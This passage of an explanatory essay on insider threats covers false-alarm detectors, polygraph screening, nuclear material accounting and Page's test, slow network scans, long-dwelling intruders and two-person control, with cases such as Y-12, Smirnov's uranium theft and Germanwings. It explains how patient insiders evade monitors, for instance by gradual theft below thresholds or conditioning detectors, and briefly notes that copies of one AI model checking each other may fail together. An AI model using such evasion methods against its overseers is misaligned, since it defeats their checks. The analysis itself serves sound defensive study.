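Other insiders need to prepare, which can expose them. A retired intelligence officer who advised Senator's team divided insider crime into five stages: exploration, experimentation, exploitation, execution and escape. Someone who has done a job for ten years may have completed the first three through honest work, and an assassin who expects to die does not need to escape. Most known saboteurs had shown worrying behaviour, but watching for it would not reveal a contented employee who is waiting for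 the right day.

Axelsson warned that an attacker might also gradually train a detector to treat his misuse as normal. For example, a database administrator who plans to steal the customer list could start making a full copy every month and call it a backup. By the third year, the copy he steals would look like all the others.

An employer could make the detector more sensitive, but false alarms would rise quickly. If the harmful act is more unusual than only 99% of honest events, a detector sensitive enough to catch it would also flag the other 1%. In Axelsson's small office, that would be 1,000 false alarms a day.

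### The alarms at Y-12

Y-12, a US government site in Tennessee, stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of nuclear bombs. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They hammered on its wall and poured blood on it.

They had set off several alarms on the way. According to *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a movable camera at the area but did not notice the intruders in the picture. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his car and surrendered.

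The guards were used to false alarms. Bunn and Sagan write that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many as the old one. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) gives an increase of nearly 25%, which is hard to reconcile with their figure. It also found that false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of all alarms between May 2012 and July 2014, even though the site had taken steps to reduce them after the break-in. Operators told the auditors that these alarms kept distracting them.

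When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested how many false alarms computer security staff would tolerate. He judged from research on power stations, paper mills and other plants that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. The operators at Y-12 were complaining when fewer than half of their alarms were false.

Broken equipment also contributed to the failure. A fixed camera covering the protesters' entry point had been out of order for about six months, so guards could not easily check an alarm from their desks. The inquiry only quotes a senior official as saying that false alarms and too much reliance on stopgaps for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent.

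The protesters were outsiders and probably knew nothing about the guards' habits, but an insider would know which alarms his colleagues ignore. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving the vault passed through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, a neighbouring building that made medical isotopes released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive American detector. The institute switched that detector off on Thursdays, so anyone who worked there would have known which day to choose for a theft.

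### A cheap test followed by a better one

Defenders of screening can reply that a test with many false alarms may still be a useful first step. Doctors use mammograms this way. Most women with a suspicious mammogram do not have cancer, but the scan shows which women may need a biopsy, a more accurate but more unpleasant test.

The strict polygraph test would flag 1,606 of the 10,000 employees, including eight of the ten spies. About 1 in 200 of those flagged would be a spy, five times the rate among all employees. If the agency then gave this group a second test that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags only 1% of loyal employees, it would flag about six of the eight remaining spies and 16 of the 1,598 loyal employees. Investigators would then have about 22 people to investigate, more than a quarter of them spies.

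If the agency skipped the polygraph and gave everyone the second test, it would catch eight spies but flag 100 loyal employees. Using both tests spares 84 of those employees from investigation but lets one or two more spies escape. It also saves money if the second test is expensive, because only 1,606 people have to take it. Later tests can't catch a spy who passes the first one, so an agency that starts with the lenient polygraph test will miss at least eight of the ten spies.

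This calculation is correct only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If nervous people tend to fail both, the second test might flag 10% of the loyal employees who failed the first. Investigators would then have 160 innocent people on their list instead of 16. Giving the same polygraph test twice would have this problem.

The larger difficulty is finding a good second test. The National Research Council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as one, so agencies had to rely on slow and expensive background investigations. At the Department of Energy, these investigations almost always cleared people who had failed the polygraph but not confessed. Most of those people were presumably loyal. But an investigation would also clear a patient insider who had not yet met a foreign agent, taken any money or copied a file, because there might be no evidence to find.

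Two-stage screening works better for computer alarms, because the second stage can be a simple question. If software flags an accountant for opening an engineering file, an analyst can ask her manager whether she is working on that project. This will resolve many false alarms in minutes, but it won't catch a thief who has arranged to be on the project.

An agency can also test fewer people. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended polygraphs only for staff who could do the most harm. If an agency tested 500 such people at the strict threshold, about 80 loyal employees would fail, few enough to investigate properly. But each loyal person would still have a 16% chance of failing. Unless spies are more common in those posts than elsewhere, someone who failed would still be about 200 times as likely to be loyal as to be a spy.

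## Theft and intrusion spread over many small steps

Screening would probably have cleared Leonid Smirnov. By 1992 he had worked for more than 25 years at Luch, a nuclear research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, and by his own account he had never taken so much as a bolt from it. His job was to weigh highly enriched uranium, give it out to research teams and keep the accounts. That year prices in Russia began to rise much faster than his pay. He read in a newspaper that people had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to do the same.

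Smirnov explained his method in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled one or two small vials with about 60 grams each. He wiped them clean, carried them out of the plant and emptied them into a jar on his balcony. Nobody searched bags, and the exits had no radiation detectors. Hobbs and Moran (2015) estimate in *Insider Threats*, a casebook for teachers, that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months.

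The thefts never showed up in the plant's accounts. Some uranium always ended up in spills and waste water, and the plant allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3%. Smirnov found that if he worked very neatly, he could keep about 1% a month for himself and stay within the allowance. He stopped only when he had passed his target of 1,200 grams and his nerves were failing.

In October 1992 Smirnov set off for Moscow with the uranium in a travel bag, wrapped in lead. He meant to leave it in a station locker while he looked for a buyer. On the platform at Podolsk he stopped to greet some neighbours. The police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from a factory, and arrested the whole group. Smirnov told the officers what was in his containers before they could open them. Investigators later put the total at 1,538 grams of uranium. He had hoped to make about $500, enough for a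 new refrigerator and stove. Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia* reports that a court convicted him in March 1993 and gave him three years' probation.

Camp suggests in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that other workers would probably have become suspicious if so much uranium had disappeared at once. Camp also criticises the plant's 3% allowance for losses as unusually high. Smirnov took about 440 grams a month. If that was 1% of what he handled, the allowance would have covered about 1.3 kilograms a month, or nearly 16 kilograms a year. A thief who stays below a monthly limit like this can keep stealing indefinitely.

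### Adding up what is missing

Nuclear plants look for such thefts through material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. At the end of each period, the accountant calculates

discrepancy = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nobody had stolen anything and every measurement were perfect, the discrepancy would be zero. But scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate, so even a plant with no theft seems to lose a little material in some months and gain a little in others.

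Suppose the monthly discrepancy at a plant where nobody is stealing has a standard deviation of 100 grams, so it falls within 100 grams of zero in about two months out of three. The managers investigate whenever more than 300 grams appear to be missing, which happens by chance about once in 740 months. An engineer then starts taking 50 grams a month. This triggers an investigation only if measurement error makes the loss look more than 250 grams bigger than it is, which happens in 0.6% of months. After three years, there is only about a 20% chance that the monthly check has led to even one investigation.

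The managers would do better to add the discrepancies together. After 36 months, the engineer has taken 1,800 grams. The measurement errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of months and is now 100 × √36, or 600 grams. The theft equals one standard deviation after four months, two after 16 and three after 36. If the managers raise an alarm when the total measured loss at 36 months exceeds three standard deviations, they will catch the engineer about half the time.

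This comparison understates the value of the cumulative check, which is much less likely to raise a false alarm. Over three years, the 36 monthly checks have about a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the managers accepted the same risk for a single cumulative check at the end, they could set the alarm at about 1,000 grams and would catch the engineer 91% of the time.

Errors cancel out like this only if they are independent. A scale that always reads slightly wrong produces the same error every month, and those errors add up as fast as the thefts do. Suppose the plant's instruments also had a constant bias of unknown size, typically 50 grams a month. The engineer's total would then never reach even one standard deviation, however long the managers waited.

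Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, calculated the effect of constant measurement biases in a model plant that would extract about ten tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. The plant balances its accounts every five working days, and the standard deviation of each balance is 4 kilograms of plutonium. Over 60 periods, the standard deviation of the total would be about 31 kilograms if the errors were independent, but the constant biases raise it to 154. Recalibrating the instruments after every period would reduce it to about 21. This is lower than 31 because an error in one period's closing stock returns with the opposite sign in the next period's opening stock, so the two cancel in the total.

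A running total might still have missed Smirnov. He offset his thefts by wasting less uranium than usual, so the apparent loss may never have risen above its normal level. To catch him, the plant would have had to measure how much uranium reached the waste. Avenhaus and colleagues also assume that nobody has falsified the data, which is risky in a case like this, where the thief did the weighing himself.

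### Page's test

A manager who waits three years to add up the losses may discover a theft long after the thief has sold the material. Sequential tests avoid this delay because the manager can check for a loss after each new measurement. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, note that these tests find a loss sooner on average than tests that wait for a fixed number of measurements.

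One of the best known is Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It is also called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The manager keeps a running total, C, and updates it every month:

new C = max(0, old C + y − k)

Here y is the month's discrepancy and k is a fixed amount the manager subtracts each month. If C rises above a limit, h, the manager investigates. Suppose k is 50 grams and h is 500, and the discrepancies in the first four months are 120, −40, 150 and 90 grams. C is 70 after the first month. In the second month it would fall to −20, so the manager sets it to zero. It then rises to 100 in the third month and 140 in the fourth. Because C can't go below zero, a run of months with apparent gains doesn't build up a credit that a thief could later use.

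*Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a technical article from the statistical software maker JMP, gives the average number of measurements before an alarm. The table applies its figures to the example plant. Both checks also react to unexplained gains, but this makes little difference here.

| Theft per month | Months until the monthly check raises an alarm | Stolen by then | Months until Page's test raises an alarm | Stolen by then |
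|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | – | 465 | – |
| 25 g | 281 | 7.0 kg | 139 | 3.5 kg |
| 50 g | 155 | 7.8 kg | 38 | 1.9 kg |
| 100 g | 44 | 4.4 kg | 10 | 1.0 kg |
| 200 g | 6.3 | 1.3 kg | 4.0 | 0.8 kg |
| 400 g | 1.2 | 0.5 kg | 2.0 | 0.8 kg |

If the engineer takes 50 grams a month, the managers would catch him in about three years on average with Page's test, instead of 13, and they would have fewer false alarms. But the simple monthly check would catch him sooner than Page's test if he took 400 grams a month, because a single large discrepancy is usually enough to set it off.

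The choice of k determines which thefts the test finds quickly. It is usually set at half the loss that the manager most wants to detect, so 25 grams would suit a theft of 50 grams a month. A small k is good for detecting small changes but makes the test slow to react to large ones, according to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026). If the thief takes less than k a month, C tends to fall back towards zero, and only a run of unlucky errors will expose him. The engineer who takes 25 grams a month therefore goes undetected for more than 11 years on average. He also needs those 11 years to collect his 3.5 kilograms, which may be longer than he is willing to wait.

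### Fifty kilograms taken in different ways

Avenhaus and colleagues compared six tests on their model plant. They set each test to have a 5% chance of a false alarm over 60 periods, about a year and a half of operation, and calculated how often it would detect various thefts. Two were versions of Page's test. One added up the discrepancies, while the other predicted each discrepancy from the earlier ones and added up the prediction errors.

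| How the thief takes the plutonium | Page's test on the discrepancies | Page's test on differences from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 9% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg spread evenly over periods 11 to 50 | 9% | 96% |
| 50 kg spread evenly over periods 1 to 40 | 9% | 99.8% |
| 50 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 5% |
| 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | 94% | 26% |

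Fifty kilograms is enough for about six bombs, by the IAEA's estimate. The first test usually misses a theft of that size because the constant biases could easily produce the same discrepancy. The second test is much less affected by biases. If the scales always read 2 kilograms too low, the predictions soon include those 2 kilograms, and a theft that starts later shows up as a change.

But a theft that lasts for all 60 periods looks just like a bias, so the predictions come to include it too. When the thief spread the 50 kilograms evenly over all 60 periods, none of the six tests detected the theft more than about 9% of the time. When he started in the first period and stopped after the 40th, the stop set off the second test's alarm in about the 50th period on average. When he took the plutonium in two blocks, starting in the tenth period, the alarm came in about the 14th.

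The plant's best defence against the steady thief is better measurement. If it recalibrated its instruments after every period, a single check of the total at the end would detect his theft of 50 kilograms about 78% of the time, according to the formula Avenhaus and colleagues use.

A clever thief would presumably choose the pattern of theft that inspectors are least likely to detect. Avenhaus and colleagues show that inspectors can best protect against him by ignoring the intermediate balances and testing only the total for the whole period. This gives them the highest chance of detection they can guarantee whatever pattern he chooses, but they have to wait until the end of the period for the result. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the quickest.

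Tests that add up losses can also miss a sudden one. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) describes a computer program that runs several tests on a plant's accounts. One test keeps a running total of discrepancies. The hardest theft for it to detect is one that happens entirely in the last period, because the total then includes the errors from all the earlier periods, which can hide the theft. In Beedgen's example, a thief takes 30 kilograms of plutonium in the 23rd and last period, and the test detects the loss only about 11% of the time. Another test, which estimates the pattern of losses from the data, raised an alarm immediately when Beedgen tried it on simulated accounts.

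Inspectors therefore need at least two tests. Avenhaus and colleagues recommend one based on the total and one based on changes, which together would detect most of the patterns they studied. They advise against using every available test, because each adds false alarms.

### Slow scans of a network

Computer intruders also divide their work into small steps. In a port scan, an outsider tries one network address after another to find machines that answer and might be vulnerable. Early detectors counted attempts within a fixed time. Snort, a widely used one, raised an alarm when one source contacted five addresses within 60 seconds, so a scanner could avoid the alarm by working more slowly.

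In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) designed a test that detects scanners without relying on how fast they scan. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail, while most attempts by legitimate visitors succeed. Jung and colleagues assumed that a legitimate visitor succeeds in 80% of first attempts to reach an address and a scanner in 20%.

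A failure is then four times as likely to come from a scanner as from a legitimate visitor. The program keeps a ratio for each visitor, starting at 1, and multiplies it by four after each failure and divides it by four after each success. It classes the visitor as a scanner when the ratio reaches 99 and as harmless when the ratio falls to 1/99. Four failures in a row are enough to flag a scanner, because 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 is 256. Jung and colleagues chose these limits to catch about 99% of scanners and wrongly flag about 1% of legitimate visitors.

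Jung and colleagues tried the program on a day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California. It found 96% of the scanners, after about four attempts each. Bro, the laboratory's existing detector, found 15%, and Snort found 13%. The comparison is biased towards the new program. Nobody knew for certain who the scanners were, so the researchers identified most of them by the share of their attempts that failed, which the program also uses to detect them. They admit that the argument is "nearly circular". A more convincing result is that their program caught every scanner that Bro had caught, after an average of four attempts instead of 21.

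Four failed connections count the same whether they take a second or a day. But the program has to remember every visitor for as long as a scan might last, and Jung and colleagues tested it only on single days. They also point out that an attacker could offset the failures by mixing in connections to servers known to be working. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, note that machines on many networks now come and go, so a legitimate visitor may fail to reach a machine that was there yesterday.

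In the experiment, the program stopped watching visitors once it had classed them as harmless, so an attacker who began with four successful connections could then have scanned freely. In Page's test, by contrast, the total never falls below zero, so a thief gains no extra protection from years of good behaviour.

An insider may not need to scan. He already knows which machines exist and has permission to use some of them, so nearly all his connections succeed.

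### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time in 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm, was 14 days, up from 11. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who are planted insiders because they typically use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies.

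Spies may hide better than other intruders, but they also have less reason to reveal themselves. A criminal who locks a company's files has to tell the company to collect a ransom, which lowers the overall median dwell time. The victim found the first evidence itself in only 52% of Mandiant's investigations. The dwell-time figures also leave out intruders nobody has discovered yet, so the true dwell time for espionage may be longer.

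Intruders who used a backdoor called Brickstorm sometimes went undetected for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time the victims discovered the intruders, they could no longer find out how the break-in began.

Short records also weaken any test that adds up small signs. If the managers of the plant in the earlier example kept only three months of accounts, they would be looking for a theft of 150 grams among errors with a standard deviation of 173 grams. They could still run Page's test after deleting the details, because its running total is a single number that they can keep for years. If the total eventually raised an alarm, they would know that material had been disappearing, but they would have few records showing who took it.

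### Access held in reserve

Adding up small signs can reveal someone only after they have started. If the engineer took all 1,800 grams in one night, his running total would look like an honest colleague's until then. The next monthly balance would almost certainly show the loss, which would be 18 times the standard deviation, but he would have up to a month to get away.

Some intruders spend years inside a network, apparently saving their access for a single attack. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), American security agencies and their foreign partners describe Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. It broke into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

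After obtaining passwords, the group did very little except study the network and make sure it could still get in. The American agencies thought this did not look like ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services, perhaps during a crisis or war with the United States. They inferred this from its choice of targets and its restraint, so they could be wrong about its intentions. If they are right, the group was saving its access for when the stakes were high, which is the best use of a lasting resource in Axelrod and Iliev's model.

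CISA (2025) warned of other Chinese intruders, whose activity overlaps with that of a group called Salt Typhoon. They also keep their access for a long time, but they use it for espionage. Spies give defenders far more chances to notice them than Volt Typhoon did, because they can be noticed each time they copy data. Defenders may also be able to add up small transfers that look innocent one by one.

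The group's members were outsiders whom nobody had given access, but once inside they behaved much like staff. They logged in with real employees' accounts and used administrative tools already on the machines. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, and they deleted some of the logs that recorded their activity.

The group had to keep stealing passwords because passwords change. In one organisation it probably copied the main password database from three servers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. A running total of copies is of little use when there is less than one a year. An alarm on every copy would probably work better, because few people have a legitimate reason to copy the whole database, though defenders would have to allow for routine backups.

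A patient insider keeps their access without having to come back for passwords. The person behind the xz backdoor, for example, could change the program's code directly for more than a year before adding the backdoor. Employers routinely renew their employees' passes and passwords, including those of an employee who is waiting to betray them.

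## Rules that limit what one person can do

Leonid Smirnov filled his vials with uranium while his colleagues were out smoking. If his institute had never left anyone alone with the uranium, he would have needed an accomplice. Rules like this apply to everyone, so an employer can use them without knowing who is disloyal, and they can restrain even a patient insider with a perfect record.

### What each rule prevents

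*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a safeguard under which nobody can reach an asset alone. A vault with two locks enforces this physically, while a rule that two officers must sign a form depends on people following it. Soldiers who handle nuclear weapons routinely work in pairs, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). Two-person approval blocks the decisive act. For example, a treasurer can prepare a fraudulent transfer but can't send it unless a colleague agrees.

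Separation of duties gives the steps of one job to different people. If one employee approves suppliers and another pays them, neither can set up a fake supplier and pay it. Separation also makes theft harder to hide. Smirnov both weighed the uranium and kept the accounts, so nobody else had figures to check against his. Someone who plans to flee the country right after a theft has less need to hide it, so separation helps against a single betrayal mainly by preventing any one person from completing all the steps.

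Narrow access keeps most staff away from the target. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, describe Glenn Souther, a Soviet spy who worked as a naval reservist at a top-secret US Navy facility. The facility kept no record of who came and went, so he could come in at odd hours and take material that had little to do with his job. Access rules also have to be enforced with locked doors. David Dale, a temporary worker at an American nuclear plant in 1979, had no permission to enter the uranium store next to his laboratory. He came in with the night shift, found the door unlocked and carried out two cans.

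Limiting access also helps investigators. In August 2014, someone at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium drained the lubricant from a turbine, causing about $200 million of damage. Bunn and Sagan (2018) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* that investigators never identified the culprit. They would have had fewer suspects if fewer people had been able to reach the turbine. But an employer can't withdraw access from someone who needs it for work, and a patient insider can wait until he has a job that requires it.

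A delay before an irreversible step gives other people time to react before the insider finishes. If a bank holds every large transfer for 24 hours, an auditor who checks the day's ten largest payments can stop a clerk's transfer to himself before it goes through. The delay helps only if someone with the power to cancel the payment looks at it during those 24 hours.

Backups limit how long the harm from sabotage lasts, provided the saboteur can't delete them too. The database administrator who deleted her former employer's data caused 1,800 hours of work, but the staff recovered the data. An insider also gains little by waiting years to destroy records that the company can quickly restore.

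Recovery is harder after a theft, because stolen nuclear material could be anywhere. Bunn and Sagan note that the US government has pressed other countries to ship plutonium and highly enriched uranium in forms that a thief would have to process chemically before making a bomb. They also warn that organisations avoid practising for disasters because practice alarms the public. In 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill for an earthquake combined with a nuclear accident. The national regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead.

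### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose 1% of a bank's staff are disloyal. If every employee can empty the vault alone, 100 in every 10,000 are both able and willing to do it. If the bank requires two people to open the vault, and each person's loyalty is independent of the other's, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The rule cuts the risk a hundredfold. The strict polygraph test in the earlier example would have cut the number of spies only fivefold, and would have failed 1,598 loyal people.

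This calculation generously assumes that the two people fail independently, and that a loyal partner always notices a betrayal and refuses to approve it. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, note that a component and its backup rarely fail independently, for example because the same external load strains both, though adding a backup generally still helps. Copies of one AI model that check each other's work may also fail together.

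The table uses invented but plausible figures to show what happens when these assumptions fail. In each pair, one person makes a request and the other approves it.

| Situation | Pairs in 10,000 that would let a betrayal through |
|---|---|
| The first person needs no approval | 100 |
| Two independent people, and loyal approvers always refuse | 1 |
| Loyal approvers let 5% of bad requests through | 6 |
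| Loyal approvers let 30% of bad requests through | 31 |
| A disloyal person can recruit one loyal partner in ten | 11 |
| Criminals coerce one pair in 1,000 | 11 |
| 30% inattention, recruitment and coercion together | 48 |

The rule in the last row removes only about half of the risk, mainly because approvers sometimes sign without reading. An approver may be busy, or the request may come from her boss and she would rather not question it.

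The bank can make collusion harder by choosing the pairs itself. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, ten of them disloyal. If it pairs everyone at random, the chance that at least two of the disloyal employees end up together is about 4%, but if the ten know about each other and can choose their partners, they can form five disloyal pairs.

Changing partners every shift stops a pair from growing too close, but it gives a patient insider more chances to meet an accomplice. Over 250 shifts with randomly chosen partners, he has about a 90% chance of working with at least one other disloyal person. He would still have to work out which partner that was, and asking the wrong one might expose him.

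### Two robberies in which both keyholders gave way

The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault. On the night of 19 December 2004, armed men took over the home of one of them, Chris Ward, and held his family. They drove Ward to the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Other men had got in there by posing as police officers, and the gang kidnapped McMullan's wife. The next day both managers went to work as usual. After the bank closed at six, they let in the robbers, who took £26.5 million over two hours.

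Prosecutors later accused Ward of taking part willingly and called his family's kidnapping a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008. On the managers' own account, neither was disloyal, and no background check could have revealed that they would put their families first. Because of the rule, the gang had to seize two households instead of one. With a third keyholder, the gang would have had to seize a third household, which an organised gang might also have managed. A time lock that kept the vault shut after closing might have worked better, because the gang would have had to move the money while other staff were in the building.

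The Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport also divided control of its vault. Two guards held keys, and each knew only part of the combination. On 26 November 1983, six armed men poured a flammable liquid over the guards and threatened them until they opened the vault. The robbers escaped with three tons of gold.

Another employee, who pretended to be a victim, had given the gang a key to the front door, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards. He couldn't have opened the vault himself, but the gang didn't need him to. Two-person control restricted the vault's keyholders, but it didn't stop him from passing on the key and information without anyone's approval.

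### How often insiders work together

Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, far more than we would expect if disloyal people came together only by chance. Conspiracies outnumbered single insiders in a Sandia study of major heists, probably in part because a thief needs help to attack a well-protected vault. A two-person rule may therefore prevent many crimes by individuals while increasing the share committed by several people.

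Many nuclear sites plan for only one insider. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet in 1998, insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The two men who killed Indira Gandhi also conspired with each other.

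In another Russian case, a group defeated separation of duties. The thieves at the Elektrokhimpribor plant included the director of stable isotope production, the deputy head of finance, and several engineers, chemists and technicians. They took 5–10% of an isotope solution and replaced it with distilled water. Some workers who knew about the thefts excused them, saying there was no other way to make money. The plant had divided the work among different people, but hardship gave many of them the same reason to steal or keep quiet.

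### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings airliner was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes how the co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit. Less than half a minute after the door closed, he set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while people outside called, knocked and finally struck the door violently. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing everyone on board. According to a BEA summary, he had practised the settings on the previous flight, also while alone.

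The Germanwings aircraft had two pilots, but neither needed the other's approval to change course. Learmount (2016) points out in *BEA's answers to the Germanwings suicide crash conundrum* that a second pilot protects passengers if the first collapses, but may not if the first becomes mentally ill.

Three days after the crash, the European regulator EASA temporarily recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard (*Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment*, 2015). A flight attendant could sit in when a pilot went to the toilet. This was weaker than two-person control, because an attendant doesn't approve the pilot's actions and may not understand them. But unless the co-pilot had overpowered her, an attendant could have let the captain back in with several minutes left to stop the descent. A pilot who acted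 close to the ground would not leave that much time.

The BEA's final report did not recommend the rule, or any change to the cockpit door. Airlines had strengthened these doors after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the BEA argued that no system could protect against threats from both inside and outside the cockpit, as Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports. The BEA focused on the co-pilot's illness. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the doctor nor the co-pilot told the authorities. The BEA wanted clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, and better support for pilots who feared losing their income if they admitted they were ill.

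EASA asked the industry whether the two-person rule worked. Pilots sent 86% of the nearly 3,800 replies. They know the cockpit best, but they were also the people the rule was meant to restrain. To keep pilots from dominating the results, the agency drew up a smaller, weighted group of 268 respondents. Of these, 165 said the measure was not effective and appropriate, and 81 said it was. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) lists harm to security as the new risk respondents named most often. Others mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The agency cautioned that the answers might not represent the industry.

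In July 2016, EASA relaxed the recommendation and let each airline assess the risks and decide for itself. Swiss and other airlines then dropped the rule.

EASA reversed its position again on 18 May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstates two people in the cockpit as the preferred approach, mainly because a lone pilot might fall ill behind a locked door. It lists four serious events since 2012 involving a lone pilot, including Germanwings and a Lufthansa incident in 2024. It also cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had adopted the rule voluntarily, as evidence that the rule's risks do not outweigh those of a pilot being locked out.

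The new advice is still voluntary, and national regulators may accept an alternative that an airline shows to be equally safe. The second person must be trained and have clear duties, including operating the door. These requirements make a reasonable case for the rule as protection against illness. The evidence that it prevents deliberate crashes is much weaker, because such crashes are too rare for anyone to detect a change in their number.

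### When more guards bring more risk

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. One of his examples, reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is a jumbo jet. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it might also explode. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine failed on one flight in 100, a plane would crash on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two, and 1.2% with three.

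Each guard is also a possible attacker. If 1% of guards are disloyal and any one of them could kill the person they protect, a team of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including a potential assassin. Adding people increases the danger from insiders when each can act alone, but reduces it when all of them must agree before anyone can act.

Guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites, so a site has to treat its guards as possible thieves too. We would need to know what share of the staff were guards to tell whether they are less honest than other staff.

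Sagan's second concern is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough, two guards are 84% effective together, but four are barely better than one, and six are useless. *Redundancy and Reliability*, which models the same problem formally, also finds that free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable.

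Bunn replied that nobody had measured these effects. If each extra guard instead reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards would be about 92% effective, with no sudden collapse. He added that a site needs enough guards to have a two-person rule, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters less in a gunfight than one among five. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls.

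A third concern is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan cites research finding that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. A bank might keep more cash in a vault because two people have to open it, so anyone who could corrupt both would be able to steal more.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects. Infiltration by disloyal guards made extra hiring backfire, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not make hiring backfire. An earlier version of the model kept supervisory capacity fixed as the number of guards grew. That assumption helps produce the bad result, and it suggests hiring supervisors along with the guards as a remedy.

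Bunn proposed using mock attacks to find out how real guard forces perform. Mock attacks would give better evidence than a simulation, if the guards don't cheat. At Y-12, managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. The contractor received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

### Several barriers and what they cost

Bunn and Sagan advise against relying on any single barrier. In one study, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would catch. A security expert carried a radioactive sample through a detector unnoticed three times out of five, although the detector's makers had been confident it would sound the alarm.

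If three barriers each stop half of all betrayals and fail independently, only one betrayal in eight gets past all three. If the same weakness defeats all of them, half still get through, so it is better to combine barriers that fail for different reasons. A bank could require two approvals for a large transfer, one of them from another city, and then hold the money for a day. A thief who had corrupted one colleague would still have to deceive or threaten a stranger in the other city and keep the victim from noticing until the next day.

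One drawback of having a second person check payments is the time it takes. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 payments a month takes about 83 hours. Checking only the ten largest takes 50 minutes, but a thief can then split one large payment into many small ones. The bank therefore also needs to limit the total that one person can send, which reduces how much any single approval can put at risk.

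Some jobs require people to act without waiting for someone else's approval. A bodyguard has to be able to shoot an attacker at once, so nobody could sensibly have required Beant Singh to ask a colleague before firing. Hospitals and power stations need emergency exceptions for the same reason. A patient insider may wait for an emergency or create one.

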